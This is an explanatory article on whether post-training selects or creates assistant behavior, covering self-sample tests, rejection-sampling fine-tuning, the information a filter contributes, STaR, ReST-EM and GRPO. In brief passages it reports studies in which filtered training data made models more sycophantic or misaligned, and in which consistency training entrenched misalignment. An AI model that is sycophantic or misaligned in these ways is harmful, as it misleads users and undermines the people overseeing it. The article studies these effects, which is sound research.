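# Training a base model on its own filtered samples: does post-training select assistant behavior or create it?

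## What the test is and what it is meant to show

Developers build a large language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a large body of text, such as web pages, books and code. The result is a base model. Post-training is all the later training that shapes how the model behaves, and it usually produces an assistant, a system that responds to requests. Some researchers think post-training mainly selects behavior, making frequent what the base model could already produce occasionally. Others think it creates behavior that the base model could not practically have produced.

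The self-sample test is an experiment on whether post-training selects assistant behavior already in the base model or creates it. A researcher has a base model write many answers, keeps the good ones, and trains the same base model on them. If the trained model behaves like an assistant, that behavior seems to have been in the base model from the start, but whether this follows depends on details that are easy to overlook.

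### From completing text to answering questions

A base model treats a question as text to continue. The continuation may be an answer, but *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) describes three other common patterns: the model repeats the question, invents more questions, or adds background. When it does answer, the answer may be incoherent or not very helpful.

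*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on post-training, compares how two models of the same size respond to the input "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Both name George W. Bush. Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organizations, a convention on plant varieties and the calendar of 2009. Its output reads like scraps of web pages, which is the kind of text the model learned to predict. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, answers in a full sentence, adds the dates of Bush's two terms, and stops.

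Post-training mostly uses two methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues next-token prediction on instructions paired with good responses, which raises the probability of those responses token by token. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes several answers, a scoring procedure rates each one as a whole, and an update makes the high-scoring answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the score comes from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer instead, an approach called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

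"Assistant behavior" includes several behaviors that may well have different origins. Two of them are answering a question instead of extending it, and stopping when the answer is complete. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens to Agents*, explains that developers put an end marker after each pretraining example, so a base model learns where documents end, which is different from learning where an answer ends. When Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, turned a base model into an assistant with 1,000 examples, they added a special token to close each turn.

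Assistant behavior also includes a polite, orderly tone and refusal of harmful requests. Zhou and colleagues included only 13 examples involving harmful requests and got safe responses to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, though to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. Finally, it includes honesty about limits. Barolo's example is a question about today's weather in Vienna, where a model without tools can invent a forecast or admit that it cannot help. An experiment can recover one of these behaviors without recovering the rest.

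### The steps

The test runs as follows.

1. Choose a base checkpoint, that is, a saved copy of a model's weights from before any training meant to make it an assistant.
2. Supply questions.
3. Have the model write answers to them, usually several per question and often inside a prompt that sets up a dialogue.
4. Filter the answers. An answer key, a program, a person, another model or the base model itself picks the ones to keep. The share kept is the acceptance rate.
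5. Fine-tune the same checkpoint on the kept answers.
6. Compare the result with the developer's ordinary post-trained model, one behavior at a time, on questions that played no part in training.

Step 5 has to use the same model that wrote the answers. If a stronger or already post-trained model wrote them, fine-tuning would copy that model's behavior into the base model, and the test would show little about the behavior the base model already had.

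The test is constructive: it tries to produce a model that behaves well without help on each answer. There are easier ways to show that good behavior lies somewhere within a base model's range. A researcher can sample a thousand answers and point to the best one, or can write the start of the answer. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) fixed the first two tokens of every response by the base model Olmo-3-7B, so that each began with a period, a blank line and the word "Okay". Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for a version trained with RL. This is strong evidence that the ability was easy to elicit, but both methods still need someone to pick the answer or supply the opening.

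The self-sample test must produce a model that answers unseen questions well on the first attempt, without help. The model must also combine behaviors that may have appeared in separate samples, such as stopping neatly in one and refusing well in another.

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, argue for much the same comparison to test what RL adds. RL can pick out rare successes that ordinary demonstrations lack, so beating SFT on those demonstrations does not show that RL created anything. They argue that RL should instead be compared with SFT on samples that a reward or a checking program has selected.

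### What follows from a success

Set out in full, the inference has three premises:

1. The base model wrote every answer in the training set, so it could already produce each of them within the sampling budget.
2. Nothing else in the procedure supplied the behavior.
3. The fine-tuned model shows the behavior on new questions about as reliably as the ordinary post-trained model does.

Therefore pretraining had already put the behavior within reach, and selection is enough to make an assistant that has it.

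A successful test shows that selection is sufficient to produce assistant behavior. It does not show that the developer's own post-training worked by selection, since demonstrations from people or stronger models may have produced the same behavior in a different way. A failed test shows even less, because the budget may have been too small or the filter poor. Li and Liu use the term "accessible support" for the behaviors a model can practically produce within finite budgets of sampling and search, so whether a behavior is within reach always depends on the budget.

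Most of the weight rests on the second premise, which is also the hardest to secure.

### Selection, or a different policy?

Zhou and colleagues gave the best-known statement of the selection view in 2023, calling it the superficial alignment hypothesis. They proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, while alignment "teaches it which subdistribution of formats should be used" with users. Their evidence was LIMA, a base model with 65 billion parameters that they fine-tuned on those 1,000 examples. Human judges rated its answers as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases.

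Lin and colleagues measured this more directly by checking how a base model ranked each token in answers written by its post-trained version. On average, the base model ranked 77.7% of the tokens first. The tokens it ranked much lower were mostly stylistic, such as greetings and connecting words, or part of disclaimers and apologies.

Neither result comes from a self-sample test. People wrote or selected LIMA's responses, and in the token comparison the base model predicts each token given the assistant's answer up to that point. Agreement in that comparison therefore shows that a base model can continue an assistant's answer, but not whether it would have started one.

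The superficial alignment hypothesis was also vague, and Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) tried to make it precise in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. For a task T and a target score δ, they define C(T_δ) as the length of the shortest program that reaches the score without any model, and C(T_δ | θ) as the length of the shortest one that reaches it with access to a model's weights θ. The hypothesis then says that many tasks with a large C(T_δ) have a small C(T_δ | θ). In their experiments, 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance on some tasks. However, with models that had only been pretrained, the best performance typically required programs of megabytes to gigabytes, and post-training cut that length by several orders of magnitude.

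This is a quantitative version of the selection view, in which pretraining makes the performance reachable and post-training shortens the program needed to reach it. But Vergara-Browne and colleagues count only the length of the finished program, not the procedure that found it. In a self-sample experiment, that procedure includes the questions and the filter, and the dispute is about those.

Lambert calls the superficial alignment hypothesis wrong. With RL on mathematics problems, base models learn to write out long chains of reasoning and score higher on a range of reasoning tests, and developers now devote a growing share of their computing power to such training. Lambert expects the idea that post-training only draws out existing potential to hold for lighter recipes but fail for the compute-heavy ones used at the frontier. The result from Wang and colleagues is evidence against the view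 that every RL gain is a newly created ability, because RL had raised the probability of the same opening that produced most of the improvement. But they studied models of 7 and 14 billion parameters, so their result does not settle what happens at the frontier.

A different objection is that the assistant is not a layer on top of the base model. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, the psychologist Lin (2026) lists as a misconception the belief that fine-tuning is a removable filter on a neutral core. SFT and RL from human feedback change the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, and so "produce a different policy rather than a pristine core plus a mask". A policy here is the model's whole pattern of responding to inputs.

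Post-training changes the model's weights, but this is compatible with selection, since the self-sample test also changes the weights and produces a different policy. The change would count against selection only if it produced behavior that would not appear in any practical number of samples from the base model.

Lin's own example, the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, shows a subtler problem. It declines some political questions, partly because of its weights and partly because of filters in the official app. A base model could plausibly write a refusal by chance, but the decision about which topics to refuse came from outside the base model.

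### Five ways in for outside information

Outside information is anything in the training signal that the base model did not supply. It can enter through the questions, the prompt, the filter, the "base" model's earlier training data, and the training method. Any experiment that trains a model on its own samples has to account for all five.

The choice of questions determines what the model practises. A set without harmful requests, for example, yields no refusals worth keeping. Variety also seems to matter. When Zhou and colleagues trained a smaller model on 2,000 examples from Stack Exchange, where the questions vary widely, it gave more helpful answers than one trained on 2,000 how-to articles from wikiHow, though they acknowledge that the two sources may differ in other ways. Having the base model write its own questions reduces this outside influence, at least when no one gives it examples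 to start from.

Lin and colleagues got base models to act as assistants without further training by placing a system prompt and three worked examples before each question. The examples showed the style they wanted, in which an answer acknowledges the query, lists the points in detail, and closes with a summary and a safety note. If a researcher samples under such a prompt and then trains the model to answer the same way without it, a step called context distillation, the model learns behavior that the prompt specified, even though the base model wrote every sample.

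A prompt template alone can greatly change a base model's score. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model from Alibaba, on five sets of mathematics problems. The model averaged 38.2% with no template and 0.0% with one that introduced a conversation between a user and an assistant.

The filter is the most visible place where outside information can enter the experiment. An answer key adds knowledge of which answers are correct, and a human judge adds taste. A post-trained model used as the judge adds the results of its own post-training, so the experiment may be selecting for assistant behavior by using an existing assistant. Having the base model judge its own samples removes that source, but someone still has to write the criteria.

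Earlier training data is harder to identify because "base" is a loose label. Some papers use it for whatever model an experiment starts from, and even a model straight out of pretraining may have been trained on a lot of assistant-like text. Liu and colleagues gave several base models 500 mathematics questions with no template. The Qwen2.5 models answered every time, which led Liu and colleagues to suspect that the pretraining data included questions joined to answers. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often, so they called it a nearly pure base model.

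Many developers also run a late stage of pretraining on selected data, known as mid-training. *Olmo 3* (2025) deliberately includes instructions and reasoning traces in this stage. *It's All Training* (2026) puts instruction following into the pretraining corpus itself, which leaves no separate stage to compare against.

Wang and colleagues showed that synthetic reasoning traces in mid-training data can have a causal effect on a model's behavior. In Olmo-3-7B's mid-training data, 83% of these traces open with "Okay". They replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a smaller version of that data and retrained from an earlier checkpoint. Accuracy on MATH-500 with "Chicken" as the opening word rose from 2.4% to 37.2%. Opening with "Okay" still helped after this change, and it had already helped before mid-training, so mid-training cannot be the only source of its effect. Still, a researcher who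 found reasoning in this model would have weak grounds for attributing it to ordinary web text.

Fine-tuning can produce assistant behavior even when the content of the examples contributes little to it. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on LIMA's responses with the instructions deleted. The resulting model won 43% of comparisons against a normally instruction-tuned version (50% would mean equal quality), while the untouched base model won 2.4%. A model trained only on poems won about 23% and would write recipes or biographies on request.

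The base model reached 24% without further training when combined with three hand-written rules, which slowly raise the probability of ending the response, penalize repetition, and shift the probabilities of 15 tokens. However, training on chess games gave no gain for Llama-2-7B. Overall, these results favor the idea that pretraining supplies the link between instructions and responses. They also mean that a self-sample experiment can succeed for reasons unrelated to its filter.

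The test needs a control in which the same checkpoint is fine-tuned, in the same format, on unfiltered samples. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports a similar comparison for methods that train a model toward consistency with its own outputs. Training on a single sample, with no selection, changed the models' alignment about as much as training on one chosen from several, and sometimes more. The evidence suggested that the change came from the labeling process, which had shifted the distribution of the training text before any selection.

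## How far filtering alone can change a model

The effect of a filter is easiest to work out in an ideal case, with unlimited samples and fine-tuning that fits its data perfectly. Real experiments depart from that case in ways that affect whether a result counts as selection.

### The filtered distribution

Write x for a question, y for a complete answer, and p₀(y|x) for the probability that the base model gives that answer. Let v(x,y) be 1 if the filter keeps the answer and 0 if it rejects it. The acceptance rate Z(x) is the total probability of all the answers that pass. Fine-tuning on sampled answers that pass a check is called rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT), and it aims at this distribution:

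p(y|x) = p₀(y|x) · v(x,y) / Z(x)

Ideal training on filtered samples reduces the probability of every rejected answer to zero and divides the probability of every accepted answer by Z(x), the fraction of the base model's samples that the filter accepts. Suppose the base model gives a wrong answer 90% of the time, one correct answer 8% of the time, and a different correct answer 2% of the time. A correctness filter accepts 10% of its samples, so after training the two correct answers have probabilities of 80% and 20%, and the first is still four times as likely as the second. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues explain in *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) that, of all the distributions that always pass the filter, this one is the closest to the starting model.

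Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far filtering moves the model. It is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one, averaged over answers from the new distribution. For every accepted answer that ratio is 1/Z(x), where Z(x) is the fraction of samples accepted, so the divergence is −log Z(x). Measured in bits (logarithms to base 2), a filter that accepts half the samples moves the model by 1 bit per answer, and one that accepts 1 in 1,000 moves it by log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. Over a 500-token answer, 10 bits averages 0.02 bits per token, so even a strict filter may barely change most next-token predictions.

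A filter that accepts everything has Z = 1 and a divergence of zero, so in the ideal case, training on unfiltered samples does not change the model. If the model does change, the cause must be something other than filtering, such as the sampling settings or the small number of samples. For example, *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model on its own solutions to coding tasks, with or without a correctness filter, raised the share of held-out tasks that it solved at least once in repeated attempts.

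### Fitting the kept answers

Ordinary next-token training on the kept answers moves the model toward the filtered distribution, p. Kruszewski and colleagues show that this training minimizes the forward KL divergence, D(p‖π), where π is the model being trained. The divergence is large when π gives little probability to an answer that p includes, so training pushes the model to cover every kind of accepted answer.

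The target of RL with a pass-or-fail reward and a penalty for moving away from the starting model approaches the same filtered distribution as the penalty shrinks. But this kind of RL minimizes the reverse divergence, D(π‖p), which allows the model to leave out whole groups of accepted answers. Two methods can therefore select from the same answers and produce different models. Kruszewski and colleagues compared methods on proofs in Lean, a language in which a program checks each proof. They started from what they call a base model, although its developer had already fine-tuned it to write proofs. GRPO, a common RL algorithm, produced a model that did much better than the starting model on the first attempt, but the starting model did better when each had 16 attempts.

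The formula also does not show how much each question counts. Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026) show in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* that training on weighted samples is forward-KL fitting with a separate multiplier for each question. If a researcher pools all the kept answers, that multiplier is the acceptance rate. A question with a rate of 50% then contributes 500 times as many examples as one with a rate of 0.1%, so the model is trained mostly on what it could already do. Keeping one answer per question, an option Lambert describes, evens out the weights, but only among questions with at least one accepted answer.

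### With a limited number of samples

If each sample passes the filter with probability Z, the chance that at least one of N samples passes is 1 − (1 − Z)^N. At an acceptance rate of 1 in 1,000, 16 samples give a 1.6% chance, 1,000 samples give 63%, and it takes about 3,000 to reach 95%. A researcher who draws 16 samples on each of 10,000 such questions can expect about 160 accepted answers. Nearly all the questions will have no accepted answer to train on, so for them the 10-bit change remains theoretical. Shu and colleagues add that further passes over the stored samples cannot supply an answer the model never wrote.

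Best-of-N selection ranks N samples per question by a score and keeps the top one, so every question has an answer. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025) contrasts this with exact rejection sampling, which accepts each sample with a probability that depends on its score and may accept very few. Because best-of-N always keeps the same fraction of samples, it keeps an answer even when all N are bad.

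If a filter keeps the best of N samples from a base model, the distribution of kept samples has a KL divergence from the base model of at most log N − (N−1)/N nats. For N = 16, this bound is 1.835 nats, or about 2.65 bits. Even for N = 1,000, it is only about 8.5 bits.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this formula, which many papers had stated as an exact value, is only an upper bound. In its counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. As N increases, the formula grows without limit, but the true divergence never exceeds 1 bit, which is −log Z for an acceptance rate of one half. The formula is nearly exact when every output is very improbable and no two have the same score, which is roughly true of long answers ranked by a fine-grained reward model.

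### What the filter contributes

Divergence measures how far the model moves, but there is also a limit on how much information the filter's choices can convey. Picking one of 16 answers conveys at most log₂ 16 = 4 bits, so doing this for 10,000 questions conveys at most 40,000 bits. That is 5,000 bytes, or roughly 800 words of plain English, which is enough for a fairly detailed set of guidelines.

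The actual amount of information is usually lower. Random choices provide no information about which answers are good. If a judge always picks the shortest answer, its choices convey only that one rule, however many questions there are. Pass-or-fail verdicts provide at most 1 bit per sample, and far less when nearly all the verdicts are the same. If 1 in 1,000 samples is accepted, each verdict provides about 0.011 bits on average.

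Models may also retain little about individual examples. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured this by training a small add-on to an already post-trained model on 2,000 addition prompts. The add-on stored about 193 bits specific to those examples with supervised fine-tuning and about 57 with GRPO, both well under 1 bit per example. These figures come from comparing training answers with similar unseen ones, so they exclude what the model learned about addition in general.

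The number of bits a filter supplies limits how much it can specify, but even a few bits can change many of the model's future answers. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) describes a learner that is unsure which of many rules applies. One example can identify the rule if only one rule fits it. For instance, "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" could all be correct replies to "What is 2 + 2?", and a single example may show which kind is wanted. A base model that sometimes answers a question and sometimes adds more questions is in a similar position.

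Selection can even pass on a trait that has no obvious connection to the selected text. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes an experiment with 740,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The researchers ranked the pairs by how much a biasing prompt widened the gap between the probabilities a scoring model gave the two answers, and kept 25,000. Depending on the prompt, training on these pairs made models more sycophantic or more misaligned than training on a random subset did. The pairs came from an existing dataset, so this does not test training on a model's own samples, but it shows that filtering alone can introduce behavior.

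### Why the acceptance rate matters

With enough samples, any model can pass the self-sample test. A language model turns its scores into next-token probabilities with the softmax function, which gives every token a probability above zero. Every finite text that the sampling rules allow therefore has a probability above zero, as Wu, Xuan and colleagues point out in *The Invisible Leash* (2025).

An untrained model that picks each token at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 writes any particular 200-token answer with a probability of 10^−1000. Given unlimited samples and a filter that accepts only that answer, RFT would still train the model to produce it. Here −log Z is about 3,300 bits, and effectively all the information in the answer comes from the filter. If instead half of a model's samples pass, the filter contributes 1 bit and the rest comes from the model.

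The statement that a base model wrote every training example is therefore weak evidence without the acceptance rate. An average rate is not enough either, because 50% over all questions could hide a rate of 1 in 1,000 for refusals. The source of the filter also matters, because the same ten bits of selection could come from an answer key or from the base model's own ratings. Lambert notes that the prompts and reward models developers use for rejection sampling are poorly documented in the literature, so readers often cannot make this calculation.

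### Filtering more than once

Further rounds of the same pass-or-fail filter do not change the ideal filtered model. All of its answers already pass, so the acceptance rate is 1 and the formula returns the same distribution.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyzes graded selection, in which people choose one of K outputs, with better outputs more likely to win, and the developer retrains the model on the chosen ones. One round can multiply the probability of any output by at most K. The average reward keeps rising as long as outputs differ in reward. Under the paper's assumptions, the loop converges to the starting model restricted to its highest-reward outputs. Even after unlimited rounds, it adds no new outputs, and those that remain keep their original relative proportions. A pass-or-fail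 filter needs only one round to restrict the model to outputs that pass.

When repeated RFT with a pass-or-fail filter brings gains, as it has for reasoning, they must come from a departure from the ideal case, and there are three candidates for that departure.

- **Finite sampling.** The first round misses answers that a later round finds.
- **A stricter filter.** Three successive filters that each accept 1 in 10 have the same combined effect as one filter that accepts 1 in 1,000. With ideal training between rounds, however, an accepted answer costs about 10 samples per round, or 30 in total, instead of 1,000.
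- **Generalization between questions.** Training on easy questions may raise the acceptance rate on a hard one from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50. The chance of an accepted answer among 16 samples then rises from 1.6% to 28%.

In Shu and colleagues' experiments with Qwen models, gains from training on one fixed set of samples levelled off, but fresh samples from the improved model brought further gains. Each experiment was a single run.

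### Samples written under a prompt

In context distillation, samples written under a prompt c, such as a list of principles, can have a high acceptance rate even if the base model would almost never have written them unprompted. For an accepted answer, the total change splits into two parts:

log [p(y|x) / p₀(y|x)] = log [p₀(y|c,x) / p₀(y|x)] − log Z_c(x)

The first part is the prompt's contribution, and Z_c(x) is the acceptance rate with the prompt. Suppose an answer has a probability of 2^−300 without the prompt and 2^−260 with it, and the filter accepts half of the prompted samples. The prompt then contributes 40 bits and the filter contributes 1. A paper that reported just the 50% acceptance rate would leave out 40 of the 41 bits that came from outside the model.

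Anyone with the base model's weights can calculate this ratio by scoring each kept answer twice. However, the ratio includes trivial changes along with important ones. A template that only marks where an answer begins may contribute many bits, because it rules out continuations in the style of a web page. Comparing the full prompt with a bare question-and-answer template would separate that effect from the effect of the prompt's guidance about how to behave.

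### New behavior from selected data

The formula for the filtered distribution treats each question separately, but a neural network uses the same weights for all of them. Training on one question can change its answers to others in ways the filter did not select for.

If ten desirable traits each appear independently in one answer out of ten, all ten appear together in 1 answer out of 10 billion. A researcher could filter for a different trait on each of ten kinds of question, keeping 10% of the answers each time, and the trained model might then show all ten traits on every kind of question. The base model could easily have written every training example, but it would practically never have given the answers that the trained model gives. So even when all the training data were selected from the base model's own samples, training may have done more than select among the answers it already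 gave.

Such side effects do occur in RL experiments. *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that training on mathematics changed which instruction-following tasks a model could solve in repeated attempts, and that training on instruction following made correct mathematical answers harder to find. The change was mostly in the first few tokens, where training re-ranked openings that the starting model already used. Re-ranking familiar openings on one kind of task can therefore change which tasks of another kind a model can solve.

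Wu and colleagues provide a sharper check. They prove that ideal reweighting by a pass-or-fail reward can never lower pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. They then compared a model called ProRL-1.5B-v2 with the model that its RL training had started from, using up to thousands of samples per question. The trained model solved 48 questions that its predecessor had not, and failed on 175 that its predecessor had solved. The losses are too numerous to fit ideal reweighting. (The predecessor was a small model trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model, so it was not a base model in the strict sense.)

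A direct test is to measure the probability that the base model assigns to the trained model's answers to new questions. Kruszewski and colleagues did this for a single Lean problem, with 16 solutions from each trained model. All the models produced solutions to which the starting model already assigned high probability. This favors selection, but the sample is small, and proofs are weak evidence about assistant behavior.

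### Accessible support and the budget

Li and Liu use their notion of accessible support to distinguish selection from creation. They compare a model's possible behaviors to a landscape. Basins contain the behaviors that the model produces under ordinary sampling, and tails contain those that appear only in many samples. Behaviors that require a series of unlikely intermediate steps lie behind barriers. Li and Liu derive four regimes of post-training from this landscape.

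In *demonstration-covered elicitation*, the behavior already lies in a basin and training makes it more stable. This can include many cases of instruction following, format and style. In *tail reweighting*, the behavior is rare on the first attempt, but filtering can select it and training can make it common. Li and Liu warn that people easily mistake this regime for creation because test scores may jump. *Barrier-crossing discovery* covers cases such as long reasoning or tasks with several tools, where training has to include search, checks on partial work, or feedback from an environment. In *unsupported regimes*, the base model gives the behavior zero probability, so training has nothing to amplify without new information.

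For a softmax model, the boundaries between these regimes are less firm than their names suggest. Li and Liu say that strict zero probability is the wrong test for such models, so "unsupported" has to mean "practically zero". Barriers are also partly a matter of degree. If each of ten steps succeeds one time in ten, all ten succeed together once in 10 billion samples, which is a very thin tail. The barrier case differs in practice because someone can check the intermediate steps. Ten rounds of selection that each keep one answer in ten need about 100 samples per final success instead of 10 billion.

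Li and Liu accept that accessibility depends on the model, the sampling method and the evaluation signal, as well as the budget. Wu and colleagues' results show how much the budget can matter. On a set of hard graph-coloring puzzles, the starting model solved 12% on the first attempt and the RL-trained model solved 96%, but with 2,048 attempts both solved every puzzle. On a leg-counting task, the trained model solved 28% on the first attempt and the starting model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts the starting model was ahead, at 40% to 30%. The same training run can therefore look like creation at a small budget and like selection, or even loss, at a large one. The length of training may matter too. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues from theory and a toy simulation that RL first makes probable answers more probable, and that longer training may later raise the probability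 of improbable ones.

A complete lack of successes doesn't prove that a model can't produce a behavior. Wu and colleagues calculate that 8,192 failed samples show, with 95% confidence, only that the success rate is below about 1 in 2,700.

The distinction is still useful, because the boundary shifts slowly as the sampling budget grows. Multiplying the number of samples by 1,000 brings only another 10 bits within reach, and a trillion samples reach about 40 bits. A behavior at 3 bits is therefore within any reasonable budget, while no such budget comes close to the random model's 3,300-bit answer. Disputes about the budget concern behaviors between these extremes. For those, the acceptance rate, reported with whether the researcher used plain sampling or also checked intermediate steps, is more informative than the label "selected" or "created".

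Donoway and colleagues propose a measure that needs no sampling budget. They add up the model's prediction loss on each new example before it trains on that example, then subtract the finished model's loss on the same number of fresh examples. If the losses on three examples are 8, 5 and 3 bits and the finished model's loss is 2 bits per example, the model has absorbed 16 − 6 = 10 bits of general structure. Random labels give a result near zero. They expect a model learning a new skill to go through a phase in which each example adds more than the last, until the examples cover all the parts of the skill. A few examples should be enough to draw out a skill the model already has. This measure is also relative, because the result depends on the training algorithm. In a self-sample test without a prompt, if training steadily improves the model's predictions, the average gain per example cannot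 exceed −log Z, averaged over the questions.

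## Keeping correct answers: from STaR to reinforcement learning

The self-sample test is simplest to try on problems with known answers, because an answer key filters samples strictly and with little effort. These experiments show little about tone or refusals, but they let researchers compare training a model on its own correct answers to training it with RL on the same questions. That comparison is hard to make for general assistants.

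### Expert iteration

The method comes from game playing. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, called it expert iteration and applied it to Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. A neural network, the "apprentice", suggests moves instantly. A tree search, the "expert", uses those suggestions to simulate thousands of continuations and choose a stronger move. The network then learns to imitate the search, which makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats. In one test, a search guided by a trained network won 97% of its games against an unguided search. For comparison, an unguided search with twice as many simulations won only 56%.

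The rules of Hex let this expert simulate the consequences of each move, so it can go beyond filtering and build sequences of moves that the network alone would hardly ever play. Most work on language models replaces the search with plain sampling and the rules with an answer key, so the expert is just the model itself plus a check on its final answers.

### STaR and the hint

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the cycle to reasoning in words. Its results are now dated, but many later experiments follow the same design. It started from GPT-J, an open base model with 6 billion parameters, and a set of questions with known answers.

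1. Place a few worked examples (ten for most tasks), each with its reasoning written out, before every question. Have the model write its own reasoning and an answer.
2. Keep the reasoning that ends in the correct answer.
3. For each question the model got wrong, ask again with the correct answer marked in the prompt. If the new reasoning reaches that answer, keep it and delete the hint.
4. Fine-tune the original GPT-J on everything kept, then return to step 1 with the new model.

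On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each, GPT-J scored 36.6% with worked examples. Fine-tuning it to give answers without reasoning raised its score to 60.0%. STaR reached 68.8% without step 3 and 72.5% with it, close to the 73.0% scored by a fine-tuned GPT-3, which is about 30 times larger. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, STaR raised accuracy from 3.1% to 10.1% without step 3 and to 10.7% with it.

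Zelikman and colleagues added step 3, which they call rationalization, because the model otherwise learns nothing from questions it fails. A model that is given the correct answer as a hint writes a justification for it, and may take steps that it would almost never take otherwise. Those steps need not support the answer. If the model could condition perfectly on the answer, its reasoning would follow exactly the filtered distribution, which contains all the reasoning that leads to that answer in the original proportions. The hint would then only speed up the sampling of accepted reasoning.

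Rationalization uses the answer key twice, once as a hint in the prompt and once to filter the samples. Deleting the hint before fine-tuning makes rationalization a form of context distillation. The training set then looks like the model's unaided work, although the model wrote part of it with hints.

How much hints matter depends on the acceptance rate. For CommonsenseQA, the final model trained on unaided reasoning for 78.2% of the questions and on hinted reasoning for another 8.5%, and most of the gain came without hints. On two-digit addition, GPT-J solved fewer than 1% of problems even with worked examples, so there were almost no correct solutions to select. One round of training that included hinted solutions raised its accuracy to 32%. Without hints, the model generally had to get good at sums of one length before it made progress on the next.

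The version without hints also used outside information, because people had written the worked examples. Its filter was weak too, since a random guess on a question with five options is correct one time in five, whatever the reasoning. Zelikman and colleagues tried sampling more randomly instead of giving hints, but this produced more correct answers with bad reasoning, and training on those made the models worse. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, could not start the loop even on addition.

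### ReST-EM

Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, ran a simpler loop, ReST-EM, on Google's much larger PaLM 2 models. They left out rationalization because in preliminary experiments it produced many more solutions with correct answers but wrong reasoning. For each of 7,500 training problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, they sampled 32 solutions using a prompt with worked examples. They kept at most ten correct solutions per problem so that easy problems would not dominate, and fine-tuned the original model on them. They then used the fine-tuned model to sample solutions for the next round.

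Accuracy on unseen MATH problems rose by about 6 percentage points for both the smaller and the larger model. Singh and colleagues also took about 5,000 questions that had at least one correct sample, and trained one model on a single self-written solution to each and another on a single human-written one. The model trained on self-written solutions did better, which they suggest is because those solutions are closer to what the model would write anyway. If so, training on human demonstrations can do worse than training on the model's own selected samples, even when every demonstration is correct.

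Their experiments also suggest why repeating the filter helps, even though a second pass would change nothing in the ideal case. One round with three times as many samples per problem gave 40.3%, while two ordinary rounds gave 41% and three gave 41.9%. Samples from an improved model therefore seem slightly more useful than extra samples from the original. The differences are small, though, and Singh and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat the runs and measure their variance. On a smaller set of coding problems, a second round made results worse, which they attribute to overfitting.

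### How GRPO uses the same answer key

Much recent work on reasoning uses RL instead of this loop, often with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question, the current model writes a group of answers, and a checking program gives each one a reward r, for instance 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. The algorithm then calculates an "advantage" for each answer, with a formula that the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) sets out:

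A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

An update raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of answers with a negative one, in proportion to the size of the advantage. The updated model then writes new answers. Limiting the size of each update keeps training stable, and many versions add a penalty for moving away from a reference model. Lambert explains that an earlier algorithm, PPO, needs a second network to estimate the expected reward, whereas GRPO takes its baseline from the other answers in the group.

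If one answer in a group of eight is correct, its advantage is about +2.65 and each wrong answer gets about −0.38. If seven are correct, each of them gets about +0.38 and the wrong one gets about −2.65. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the question has no effect on the update.

RFT discards wrong answers, while GRPO trains the model to make them less likely. If RFT keeps every correct answer, a question with seven correct answers counts seven times as much as a question with one, whereas under GRPO the positive advantages add up to 2.65 for both. Single-round RFT also trains only on samples from the starting model, while GRPO draws new ones at every step.

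### The same questions under both methods

Chaudhry (2026), in *Is It RL or Data?*, asked whether RFT could match GRPO if both used the same questions and the same checking program. The model was Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Base, which solves 88% of a 500-problem sample from GSM8K even without fine-tuning. GPT-J, a larger model, reached only 10.7% on GSM8K after STaR. The label "base" may not fully fit Qwen3-4B-Base, since Liu and colleagues raised doubts about Alibaba's earlier Qwen2.5 models.

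A typical problem in this synthetic task is to take the whole numbers from 3 to 51, keep the even ones, keep those divisible by 8, square each, reverse its digits, and report the median (652). Chaudhry sampled eight answers per problem from the base model and called a problem easy if at least six were correct, medium if two to five were, and hard if at most one was. The three training sets were 100 easy questions, a mixed set of 100, and a "curated" set of the 73 mixed questions that the base model got right on some attempts and wrong on others.

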